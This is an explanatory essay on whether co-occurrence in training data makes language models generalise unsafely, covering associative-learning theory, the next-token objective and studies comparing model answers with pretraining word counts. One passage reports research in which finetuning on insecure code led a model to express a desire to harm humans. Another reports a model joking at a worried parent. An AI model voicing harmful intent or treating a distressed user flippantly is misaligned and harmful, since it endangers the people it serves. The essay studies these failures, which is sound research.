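# Whether Co-occurrence in Training Data Alone Makes Language Models Generalise Unsafely

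## What does it mean for a model to learn an association from co-occurrence?

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Much of what they learn comes from which words, facts, styles and behaviours appear together in their training text. Some of these pairings are worth learning, such as "Paris" with "the capital of France". Others are accidents of how people wrote or assembled the data, and a model can apply them where they make no sense. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's assistant Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

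Whether co-occurrence alone can produce such failures, and more dangerous ones, depends a good deal on what "alone" means. A model that learns a meaningless coincidence fails differently from one that draws a reasonable conclusion from unrepresentative data.

### How training works

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The phrase "persistent homology", from *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026), may become two whole-word tokens or several fragments, depending on the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. The smallest model therefore needs more tokens to cover the same text.

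Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that the true token gets a higher probability. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the quantity to maximise, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives in compact form, is

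log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ given x₁) + … + log P(xₙ given x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

averaged over the training text. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A true token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit; one to which it gave 0.05 costs about 4.3 bits. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, to causes, or to what the writer of the text was trying to do. An earlier token matters only so far as it helps to forecast a later one.

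Developers call the first and largest stage pretraining. For its largest model, the K2 team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. Programs generated roughly 10 trillion of the tokens in the team's pretraining data, so a pattern in their output could recur across a vast number of documents. In a shorter stage that followed, the team trained the model with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully.

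Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that such a model can act as a crude assistant if it is given the start of a dialogue and left to fill in the assistant's turns. Developers turn it into a proper assistant through post-training. They train it on conversations that contain good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a person, a program or another model scores the answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Finetuning is the general name for further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether to build a product or to run an experiment.

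When the finetuning data consist of requests paired with responses, the sum in the formula runs only over the tokens of the response. The model predicts each of these tokens from the request and the response so far, so anything in the request, including its topic, phrasing and even punctuation, can help it predict the response. In post-training, co-occurrence therefore usually means that some feature of the requests tends to appear with some way of answering.

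Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, but the ratio varies. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of 0.6 billion post-training tokens and 4 trillion pretraining tokens, or about one for every 6,700. The K2 team used 330 billion tokens for supervised finetuning of its largest model, or roughly one for every 46 in pretraining. The claim that post-training is too small to teach a model anything new would therefore be more plausible for some models than for others.

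### What counts as appearing together

Co-occurrence means that two items appear together in the training data. The items may be words, facts, styles of writing or kinds of behaviour. How close they must be to count as "together" is partly a matter of choice, and it helps to distinguish three scales.

Co-occurrence in its narrowest sense means appearing in the same passage. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), counted a pair whenever the second word followed the first within a window of five words. They observed that a narrow window picks out fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", while a wide one picks out words that share a theme. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) instead counts by the sentence to compare the predictions of the open OLMo 2 models with the raw word counts in their training data.

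*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) sets a stricter test. Under its definition, "Paris" co-occurs statistically with "France" and "capital city" only if it is more likely than any other city to appear in a passage with them. A passage that colours London red, Paris green and Rome blue, then says that the capital of France is the green city, conveys the fact but fails this test, because all three cities appear with France equally often.

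Within a document, the two items may be paragraphs apart. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) counts pairs within training chunks of 512 tokens, and finds that models rely on these counts early in training but later improve in ways the counts do not explain. Sequence length also limits how far apart the items can be. The K2 models are pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so during that stage no item can directly help predict another that is farther away than that.

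At the widest scale, the associated items appear in separate documents about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues invented a country, Andoria, whose capital, Copperton, is famous for its lion. One sentence gives the capital and another gives the animal. Andoria and the lion need never appear together, so a model can connect them only through what it has retained about Copperton in its weights. Marks and colleagues describe a related experiment, in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no demonstrations of this, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

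### Contiguity, contingency and mutual information

Contiguity means that two items appear together, whether or not one makes the other more likely. David Hume thought ideas become linked through contiguity, resemblance, and cause and effect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Associationist Theories of Thought*). *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure* (Alcalá, Miller and colleagues, 2023) defines contiguity as closeness in time and space. It dates a shift of interest towards contingency to the 1960s, after animal experiments had shown that pairing two events is not always enough for learning. In text, contiguity is the number of passages that contain both items.

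Contingency is the degree to which one item changes the probability of another:

contingency = P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

Suppose that *a* passages contain both A and B, *b* contain only A, *c* contain only B and *d* contain neither. The contingency of B on A is then *a*/(*a*+*b*) − *c*/(*c*+*d*), a formula Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey give in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (2019). It ranges from −1 to +1, and at zero B is equally common in passages with and without A. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* points out that contingency, unlike a correlation coefficient, has a direction, so the contingency of B on A need not equal that of A on B.

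People are not good at noticing a contingency of zero when the outcome is common. Chow and colleagues give the example of echinacea, a herbal remedy for colds. Most colds clear up anyway, so people who take it usually recover, and many conclude that it works, despite a good deal of evidence that it doesn't.

Pointwise mutual information, here simply mutual information, compares how often a pair appears with how often it would appear by chance:

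mutual information = log₂ [ P(A and B) / ( P(A) × P(B) ) ]

Pointwise mutual information is zero when the items are independent, and each additional bit means the pair is twice as frequent relative to chance. Church and Hanks applied a close variant to 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987. The word "honorary" came shortly before "doctor" 12 times and scored 11.3. The word "a" came shortly before "doctors" 41 times but scored only 0.95, which is less often than chance after allowing for the width of the window. This pair scored lower despite being more frequent because "a" is common throughout the text.

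An invented corpus of 1,000 passages shows how the measures give different results. Item A appears in 200 of the passages, and item B appears in 100 of those 200. The frequency of B in the other 800 passages varies.

| | B common elsewhere | B rare elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with both A and B | 100 | 100 |
| Passages with A only | 100 | 100 |
| Passages with B only | 400 | 40 |
| Passages with neither | 400 | 760 |
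| P(B given A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Contingency | 0 | 0.45 |
| P(A) × P(B) | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | about 1.84 bits |

A and B appear together 100 times in each corpus, so counting only the pairs would not distinguish the two corpora. In the corpus where B is also common without A, A does not help predict B. In the corpus where B is otherwise rare, B is ten times as likely when A is present as when it is absent, and the pair appears about 3.6 times as often as it would by chance.

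Contingency and mutual information are both zero when two items are unrelated, but they can rank related pairs differently. If two rare items each appear in 10 passages but share only one, their mutual information is about 3.3 bits, well above the 1.84 in the table. Their contingency is only 0.09 and depends entirely on that one shared passage. Church and Hanks ignored pairs with a count of five or fewer for this sort of reason. Contingency also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. In the case where B is rare elsewhere, the contingency of B on A is 0.45, while that of A on B is about 0.60.

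These quantities all describe the text, whereas a learned association is a property of the model. After training, the presence of A in the context changes the probability that the model gives to B. That change may match the contingency in the text, exceed it or fall short of it. A learned association is also less than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes associating green with toucans, where one idea merely brings up the other, from thinking that a toucan is green. A language model might write "toucans are green" because of the association alone, so the sentence does not show which of the two the model has.

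### What "alone" can mean

The claim that a model went wrong through co-occurrence alone can describe three different situations. In the simplest, A and B often appear together only because B is common, as in the left-hand column of the table, so the presence of A doesn't make B more likely. If a model still learned to predict B from A, co-occurrence alone would be responsible, and the model would be making the same mistake as the echinacea drinker.

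A pairing can also predict well in the training data but badly outside it. Murray and colleagues imagine a coding dataset whose prompts use unusually formal vocabulary, from which a model might learn that formal language signals a request for code. Suppose, using the figures from the right-hand column, that formal wording raises the chance of a reply in code from 5 to 50 per cent in the training conversations. Among the people who use the finished assistant, formal wording may not make a request for code any more likely. The model has then learned an accurate pattern from data that don't represent how people use it. This is a spurious correlation, a relation that holds in the training data but not in the cases where people will use the model, or not for the reason its developers intended. Measuring contingency over the training data will not reveal the problem, because the relation does hold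 there.

Other pairings are evidence about who is speaking, because people are fairly consistent in what they write. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring the persona can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Marks and colleagues build a general account on this idea. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that request.

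In their leading example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans. On this account, the two behaviours are connected because somebody who plants vulnerabilities in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. *Story Imprinting* (2026) extends the idea to third-person stories about human characters. Finetuning on these stories can pass the characters' traits to the assistant, although the stories give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like.

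Co-occurrence alone seems unlikely to explain such results. The model draws a conclusion from the new data that goes well beyond the items that appeared together, and that conclusion depends on what pretraining had already taught it about people. It may even be a reasonable guess about who wrote the data. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and a real dataset may fit more than one description. For example, formal wording could be both an accident of how the dataset was put together and a hint about the kind of person who is writing.

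### When a wrong association is unsafe

Many bad associations do little damage. Zhang and colleagues cite the tendency of language models to name Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada, because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" so often in the training text. Anyone can check the answer, and the mistake usually hurts nobody. Haiku's denial of a correct sum is a similarly minor error.

Unsafe generalisation is the narrower case in which a model carries a learned pattern into a new context and behaves in a harmful, discriminatory, deceptive or badly misjudged way as a result. Murray and colleagues found an example in Claude Opus 4.5. A user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room while his friend was crying. The model called this an amusing little riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey. Solving a riddle would have been welcome in another context, but here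 the model answered a worried parent with a joke.

Whether a learned association is unsafe depends on the setting as much as on the association. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. It rates the risk higher for AI agents because they act on their own, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. For example, a model that is wrong about which file is the backup is a nuisance in a chat window, but it can delete somebody's work if it is running as an agent with permission to delete files.

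## Does next-word training learn what occurs together or what predicts what?

A language model would make the echinacea drinker's mistake if training strengthened a link every time two items appeared together. Psychologists long assumed that animals learn in roughly this way. Rat experiments in the late 1960s changed their minds and led to an equation very close to the one used to train language models.

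### Pairings that teach nothing

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, kept the number of pairings between a tone and a shock fixed and varied how many shocks came without the tone. ("CS" stands for conditioned stimulus, here the tone.) After 24 rats had learned to press a bar for food, Rescorla removed the bars and played the two-minute tone 12 times a day for five days. One group received 12 brief shocks a day at random times, so a shock was as likely without the tone as with it. A second group had the same schedule minus the shocks that fell outside the tone, so on average the two groups had the same number of tone–shock pairings. A third group had as few shocks as the second, but at random times.

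Rats that expect a shock stop pressing the bar. When the bars were put back and the tone played again, only the second group pressed much more slowly.

In a follow-up with 80 rats, Rescorla set the probability of a shock separately for two-minute periods with and without the tone. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats that faced a probability of 0.1 during the tone and no shocks otherwise feared the tone considerably more than rats that faced 0.4 at all times, even though they experienced fewer pairings of tone and shock (about 6 over 60 tones, compared with about 24).

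So fear followed contingency, but contingency does not fully explain it either, as Kamin reported at about the same time in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. Kamin presented rats with a noise and a light together, followed by a shock. Some of the rats had already learned that the noise alone signalled a shock. Kamin then tested the light by itself, scoring its effect on bar pressing from 0.50 (no effect) down to 0 (the rat stops pressing altogether).

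| Trials with noise alone | Trials with noise and light | Score for light alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.44 |

Eight trials were enough to teach rats with no earlier training about the light. Rats already trained with the noise learned almost nothing about the light from the same eight trials, and behaved much like rats that had never encountered it. Psychologists call this blocking. A shock followed the light every time, so the light had a positive contingency with shock, but it added nothing to what the noise already predicted.

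Kamin first suspected that the rats had not noticed the light, but most of them pressed more on the first trial that combined it with the noise, so they had noticed it. Kamin next tested whether blocking would disappear if the light carried new information, by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when adding the light. The score for the light fell to 0.14, which means the rats had learned about it. When the shock was 4 milliamps throughout, the score was 0.36, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength. To explain these results, Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret blocking, so *PALMS* (2026) simulates it with two rival models.

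### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula, which they published in 1972. For each cue present on a trial,

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's associative strength, or weight. ΣV, the sum of the weights of all the cues present, is the prediction. The outcome λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. α and β set how quickly the animal learns about that cue and that outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. In Kamin's experiment, the noise already had a weight close to 1 when the light was added, so the error was close to 0 and the light gained almost no weight.

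The formula contains no probabilities, but it can still produce Rescorla's results. As Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, explain, the trick is to count the surroundings as a cue that is always present. With equal learning rates for shock and no shock, the weight of the surroundings settles at the probability of a shock without the tone. The combined weight of surroundings and tone settles at the probability with the tone. The tone's own weight is therefore

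V(tone) = P(shock given tone) − P(shock given no tone)

which is exactly the contingency. For the rats that faced 0.4 at all times, the surroundings end with a weight of 0.4 and the tone with 0. For those that faced 0.1 during the tone only, the tone ends with 0.1.

A stranger prediction is that further pairings can weaken an association. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter on computational neuroscience, gives the example of a barista with two customers who each tip a dollar when they come in separately. If they come in together, the barista expects two dollars. If they leave only one dollar in total, the barista expects less from each of them next time. Animals show the same effect when two signals that each predicted a reward appear together and only one reward follows.

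The rule also makes some wrong predictions. *Learning to predict* notes that the rule updates weights only for cues that are present, whereas animals sometimes change their response to an absent cue. For example, if a rat learns about two signals together and then about one alone, its response to the other can weaken.

People, too, learn partly as the rule describes. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which volunteers diagnosed imaginary patients. One symptom was equally good evidence for a common disease and a rare one, but volunteers shown that symptom chose the rare disease more often. A simple network trained by the same rule made the same error. In prediction-error learning, the weight of one cue depends on which others were available, so the learner does not simply store the probability of an outcome given each cue.

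### The same error term in language models

A derivation for the simplest kind of next-word model shows how close the resemblance is. Let xᵢ be 1 if cue *i* is in the context and 0 otherwise, and let wₖᵢ be the weight from cue *i* to word *k*. The model adds up the weights to give each word a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

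Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the true next word, *t*. This cost, known as cross-entropy loss, is

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Let yₖ be 1 for the true word and 0 for every other word. Differentiating with respect to a logit, and then applying the chain rule to reach the weight, gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

∂L/∂wₖᵢ = (pₖ − yₖ) xᵢ

Training moves each weight a small step against this gradient, with η as the size of the step:

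change in wₖᵢ = η (yₖ − pₖ) xᵢ

This is outcome minus prediction, multiplied by the presence of the cue, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the model already predicts the word well from the other cues, little error is left, so the weight from a new cue changes little. Whenever cue A appears without word B, the weight from A to B goes down in proportion to the probability the model assigned to B.

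The two rules minimise different measures of error. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is gradient descent on squared error, and engineers had known it since 1960 as the Widrow–Hoff rule. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes its later use in research on how people learn language. Next-word training minimises cross-entropy, and its prediction is a probability that never reaches 1. If a cue is always followed by the same word, a small error therefore remains, and the weight keeps growing, more and more slowly, without reaching a final value.

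What happens to a cue with zero contingency? Take the earlier invented corpus in which half of the passages contain B, whether or not they contain A. A next-word model usually has a bias, a weight that applies in every context and plays the part of Rescorla's surroundings. Averaged over the corpus, the gradient for the weight from A to B is

P(A) × [predicted P(B given A) − actual P(B given A)]

Once the bias matches the base rate of 0.5, the prediction is right whether or not A is present. With A's weight at zero, the average gradient is then zero, and any other weight would raise the loss. In the other corpus, B appears in half of the passages with A and in 5 per cent of the rest. The bias therefore settles at the logit of 5 per cent, and A's weight must be about 2.94 to raise the prediction to 50 per cent when A is present.

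This result holds only once the bias has learned. Early in training, the model underestimates B everywhere, so training on examples that contain A raises A's weight along with the bias. In the corpus with zero contingency, with weights starting at zero and small steps under the squared-error rule, A's weight rises to about 0.07 before drifting back to zero. A model that stops training early could therefore keep a small association between A and B that reflects only their occurring together.

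### Two cues that always arrive together

A harder case for the learner is one in which cue C really drives the outcome and cue A always accompanies it. In the text, A and C then predict the outcome equally well. The Rescorla–Wagner rule shares the weight between them in a way that depends on the history of training:

| Training | Final weight of C | Final weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and C together, at equal learning rates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
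| A and C together, with A learned three times as fast | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C alone first, then A and C together | 1 | 0 |
| A and C together, mixed with C alone and the outcome | 1 | 0 |
| A and C together, mixed with A alone and no outcome | 1 | 0 |

When cues A and C both start from zero, each receives the same correction on every trial until their weights add up to 1. A alone then produces half of the full prediction, although it never caused the outcome. More training on the same data will not remove A's weight, because the prediction error is already zero. If C is learned first, no error remains and A gains no weight. Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, may work partly through a similar effect.

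Under cross-entropy, the cues also share the weight equally. Suppose a word has a probability of 5 per cent without either cue and 50 per cent with both, a difference of 2.94 in log-odds. Each cue then gets half of that difference, so A alone raises the word's probability from 5 to about 19 per cent. The data can't be used to check whether 19 per cent is correct, since A never appears alone.

Kamin found a result in rats similar to the second row of the table. After training with a light and a faint noise together, the rats scored 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, so they had learned almost entirely about the light, the stronger signal. This is called overshadowing. If the accidental cue is the more conspicuous one, it can end up with most of the weight.

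This simplified illustration has fixed cues and a single layer of weights. A deep transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns its own internal features and uses them across many words and contexts, so a correction made on one passage can change predictions about others. This can help if other contexts show that A is irrelevant, but it can also spread the mistake. The model also has limited capacity, so it may learn a rough rule that covers many passages instead of an exact one.

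Some features are easier to learn than others, much like the faster cue in the table. A simple feature such as the tone of a request can gain weight before the model has learned to interpret the request. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces one such preference to gradient descent's bias towards low-rank solutions, which reuse a few shared patterns. Finally, because the data are finite, two unrelated items will often show a small contingency by chance, and a large enough model can learn it.

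### What helps to predict the next word

Even a language model that predicted perfectly would have a more basic problem. It is trained to predict words in documents, so it learns which pieces of text predict others, and what predicts the next word need not be true, causal or intended.

For example, the next words of an often-repeated myth are easy to predict, and a model that predicts them correctly has no error to learn from. Umbrellas predict rain in a story, although they don't cause it. Formal wording can predict a reply in code, as in the earlier example, even if nobody intended it to. In each case the model has learned a real contingency in its data. That contingency becomes a spurious correlation only when somebody uses the model for something other than predicting text, such as finding out whether the myth is true.

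In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang gave LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, six countries with their capitals and asked for the capital of a seventh. The model was right 96 per cent of the time when the capital was also the country's largest city, but only 58 per cent of the time when it was not. In half of the examples the capital was not the largest city, so the prompt made it fairly clear that the question was not about size. Large cities probably appear more often in the training text, though Wibisono and Wang did not measure this.

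Word embeddings show how much a model can get from contingencies of this kind. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector. In one popular method, training takes each real pair of nearby words, *w* and *c*, and also draws *k* random words as false partners for *w*. It then adjusts the vectors so that their dot product, *s*, separates the real pairs from the false ones. Write N(w, c) for the number of times the pair appears, N(w) for the number of pairs that contain *w*, and σ for the logistic function, which turns *s* into a probability. For this pair, training maximises

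N(w, c) log σ(s) + k N(w) P(c) log σ(−s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = log [ P(w and c) / ( P(w) × P(c) ) ] − log k

The first term is the mutual information of the two words, in natural logarithms, and the second is a constant. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg derived this result in 2014. Two words that appear together only as often as chance would predict have zero mutual information, so the method does not learn raw counts. The random partners serve the same purpose as the shocks that Rescorla gave without the tone.

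The formula holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough. In practice each has a few hundred numbers, while the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so the vectors form a compressed version, or factorisation, of the full table of mutual information. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they never appear together, so a pairing learned for one word can carry over to a similar one.

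Wibisono and Wang show that co-occurrence can produce what looks like reasoning by analogy. They study a simple model that predicts each word from the other words in its sentence and ignores their order. Given several countries with their capitals and then a new country, the model can name the right capital, and they prove that it will do so under certain conditions on the training sentences and the length of the prompt. The model can do this without inferring that the task is about capitals, because the last country in the prompt often appeared with its own capital in the training sentences.

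In Wibisono and Wang's experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the training sentences were built. It was zero when every sentence contained exactly one related pair, but perfect when half of the sentences contained two pairs and the rest none, even after the researchers broke up half of the pairs at random. They regard the zeros as an artefact of using cross-entropy loss on unrealistic data. No method that ignored order could do tasks such as giving the first letter of an unfamiliar word. They also stress that their proof does not show that transformers complete analogies the way it describes, so it is best read as a warning that a correct answer does not prove how a model reached it.

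### Direct tests in language models

A language model can form an association in its weights during training or in its working memory of the current prompt. Most direct tests borrowed from psychology examine associations formed from the prompt. These tests are easier to run, but the derivation above is about associations formed in the weights.

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) reports the closest test of blocking. Attention is the part of a transformer that looks up earlier tokens, and Qiao compared several versions of it in small models with one or two layers. The models learned only to recall arbitrary pairs from their input. Qiao then showed them cue A with an outcome four times, followed by A and B together with the same outcome four times. To see what the models had stored about B, Qiao combined B with another cue that predicted a different outcome. If A had blocked learning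 about B, the models should predict the other cue's outcome.

A one-layer model with a version of attention called DeltaNet scored 0.259 on a measure where zero means no blocking. DeltaNet stores only the difference between a new value and what its memory would already return, and Qiao proves that this matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. Softmax attention, the standard version in transformers, scored 0.006. It keeps all the earlier tokens and blends the ones that match, so it has no error term that could produce blocking.

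The same difference appears when the outcome paired with a cue changes. Qiao paired a cue five times with one outcome and then five times with another. DeltaNet retained about 7 per cent of the first association, and softmax attention retained about 68 per cent. A standard transformer, although trained by prediction error, may therefore still learn from its prompt more by what occurs together than by what predicts what. It is unclear how far this holds for large models with many layers, because they can learn to compare and discount earlier examples.

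Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, instead asked larger models to judge how effective a medicine was, from 0 to 100. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 imaginary patients, some of whom had taken the medicine and some of whom had recovered. In every list, recovery was equally common with and without the medicine, so the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-Mini averaged about 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, and even Gemini did so only about a fifth of the time.

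The evidence is too weak to support Carro and colleagues' conclusion that such models repeat causal language without understanding it. They tested no medicine that worked, so we can't tell whether the ratings would have risen with the contingency. As they acknowledge, a model that avoids the ends of a scale would also seem to believe that a useless medicine works. All three models are now old, and the test did not prompt them to reason step by step. Still, a rating of 76 for a useless drug would be bad medical advice, whatever the cause.

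Two other papers use terms from associative learning without separating contiguity from contingency. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated a pair of tokens in the prompts of six open models until the models reliably predicted the second token from the first. Accuracy reached 90 to 100 per cent, and pairs whose internal representations were moderately similar at the start became less similar. This effect was stronger when the second token resembled many other possible partners, so what the models had learned in training did affect the new association. But the second token followed the first every time and never appeared without it, so contiguity and contingency rose together and the experiment cannot show which one mattered. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) adapts the Rescorla–Wagner rule as an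 analogy for how much each piece of a prompt influences the answer, and does not test conditioning.

We found no clean test of blocking or contingency in the weights of a language model, though one may well exist. Such a test would not be hard to design. To test contingency, researchers could train copies of a model on documents in which A and B appear together equally often, but vary how often B appears without A. To test blocking, they could train one copy first on documents in which C predicts B, then on documents in which A and C appear together with B, and train another copy only on the second set. If the linear account carries over to deep networks, the first copy should produce B in response to A alone much less often than the second.

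## How closely do models' answers follow word counts in pretraining text?

Researchers can study associations in a model's weights without training new copies of it. If the pretraining text is public, they can count how often two words appear together and compare the counts with the model's answers. Most of these studies use facts, because a fact has a subject, a relation and an object that are easy to search for. For example, researchers count the documents or sentences that contain both "Canada" and "Ottawa", then give the model "The capital of Canada is" and record which word it ranks first.

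Models usually do better on facts whose subject and object often appear together. This is weak evidence that they rely on co-occurrence, because frequent pairs are also more often true. For example, "Ottawa" appears with "Canada" partly because people keep writing that it is the capital. A model that had learned the fact from those sentences and a model that only counted words would both do well on common facts. Cases where the most frequent partner is the wrong answer are more informative.

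### When the most frequent partner is wrong

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in four open models, the largest being the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They counted two words as a pair if both appeared in the same document of the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to pretrain all four models.

The paper gives naming Toronto as Canada's capital only as a hypothetical error, with 246 pairings for Toronto and 19 for Ottawa. It also lists real errors. GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents), when the right answer was Nokia (1,744). It also said that *La Promesse* came from France (3,420) instead of Belgium (87).

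In the Bell Labs error, the model seems to have followed contiguity rather than contingency. "Google" is probably a much more common word than "Nokia", so it will appear in more documents alongside almost any other term. A mention of Bell Labs may still raise the chance of "Nokia" by a larger factor than it raises the chance of "Google". We can't check this because Kang and Choi do not give the separate word counts for this example.

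In 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This share was 0 when the right answer appeared in every document that mentioned the subject, and 95 per cent when it appeared in almost none of them. Some of that rise is automatic, since nearly any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. In the other 62 per cent of errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject no more often than the right answer did, so a preference for words that often appear with the subject can't explain them.

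Kang and Choi also tried answering the questions by counting alone. For each question they took a list of answers of the right kind, such as cities, and picked the one that appeared most often with the subject. This method answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, roughly as many as GPT-J. A good score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the relation it is asked about.

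Larger models knew more facts, but they too did worse on rare pairs. So did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to count pairs in the Pile instead of OpenAI's training data, which was not available. Finetuning GPT-J on a set of facts with the most frequent pairs removed helped it memorise the rare facts in that set, but not recall others.

### From correlation to cause

The direct way to find out whether counts cause answers is to change the counts and retrain the model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, considered this too expensive and tried to estimate the effect from existing data. They studied 32 models from the BERT family, which fill in a missing word in a sentence, and tested for three shortcuts:

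- **Exact match:** the model repeats the object from a sentence that appeared word for word in training.
- **Pattern and object:** the model gives the object that most often completes a phrase such as "is the capital of", whatever the subject.
- **Subject and object:** the model gives the object that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the phrase.

Their method starts with a diagram of everything they think affects the training text and the answers. The diagram determines which other factors, Z, they must hold fixed to isolate the effect of X on Y:

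P(Y given do(X)) = Σ P(Y given X and Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Here do(X) means setting X deliberately instead of just observing it. For the third shortcut, the researchers compared each subject's most frequent partner with its second most frequent, while holding the rough size of the count fixed. For example, the web browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. If a model strongly favours Apple whatever the question, the rest of the sentence has little effect on its answer.

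To vary the question, the researchers wrote 194 phrases that change its meaning but still call for the same type of answer. One was "is not the capital of", and in one of their examples, the model still completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

The table gives the estimated effects for four of the models. On this scale, a model that always used the shortcut would score 100, and one that always gave the correct answer would score between 0 and 2.

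| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Co-occurrence with the subject had a real but limited effect on most of these models. The result was stable, averaging 17.83, across 25 copies of BERT-base that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. RoBERTa relied more on the phrase than on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be because, unlike the other models, it had no training task about how sentences follow one another.

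The averages combine relations with very different results. Across the 25 copies, the effect of the subject's most frequent partner was about 58 for capitals and manufacturers, but only 2 for places of birth.

The estimates will be wrong if the diagram leaves out something that affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test for this from the data alone. Relying on co-occurrence can also be sensible. If a model has never learned where Enrico Fermi was born, an Italian city is a good guess from his name. The facts in this study came from Wikipedia, which was in the training data, but a model does not retain everything it was trained on.

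Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 is the newest model in either, and neither study let a model reason at length or look up the answer, as current assistants can. Later studies examine how models store facts, not only which word they rank first, and control better for words that are common everywhere.

### How frequency affects the way a model stores facts

For some relations, a single linear formula, W × s + b, converts s, the list of numbers that represents a subject inside a model, into the numbers from which the model predicts the object. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

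In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when such formulas appear. They fitted one formula for each of about 25 relations, using eight examples per relation. To test a formula, they used it to edit, for example, the model's numbers for Miles Davis, and checked whether the model then predicted the guitar. A relation's score is the proportion of edits that work. They tested GPT-J and two OLMo models. For the OLMo models, they repeated the test at eight points in training and counted pairs in the exact sequences the model had been trained on by each point.

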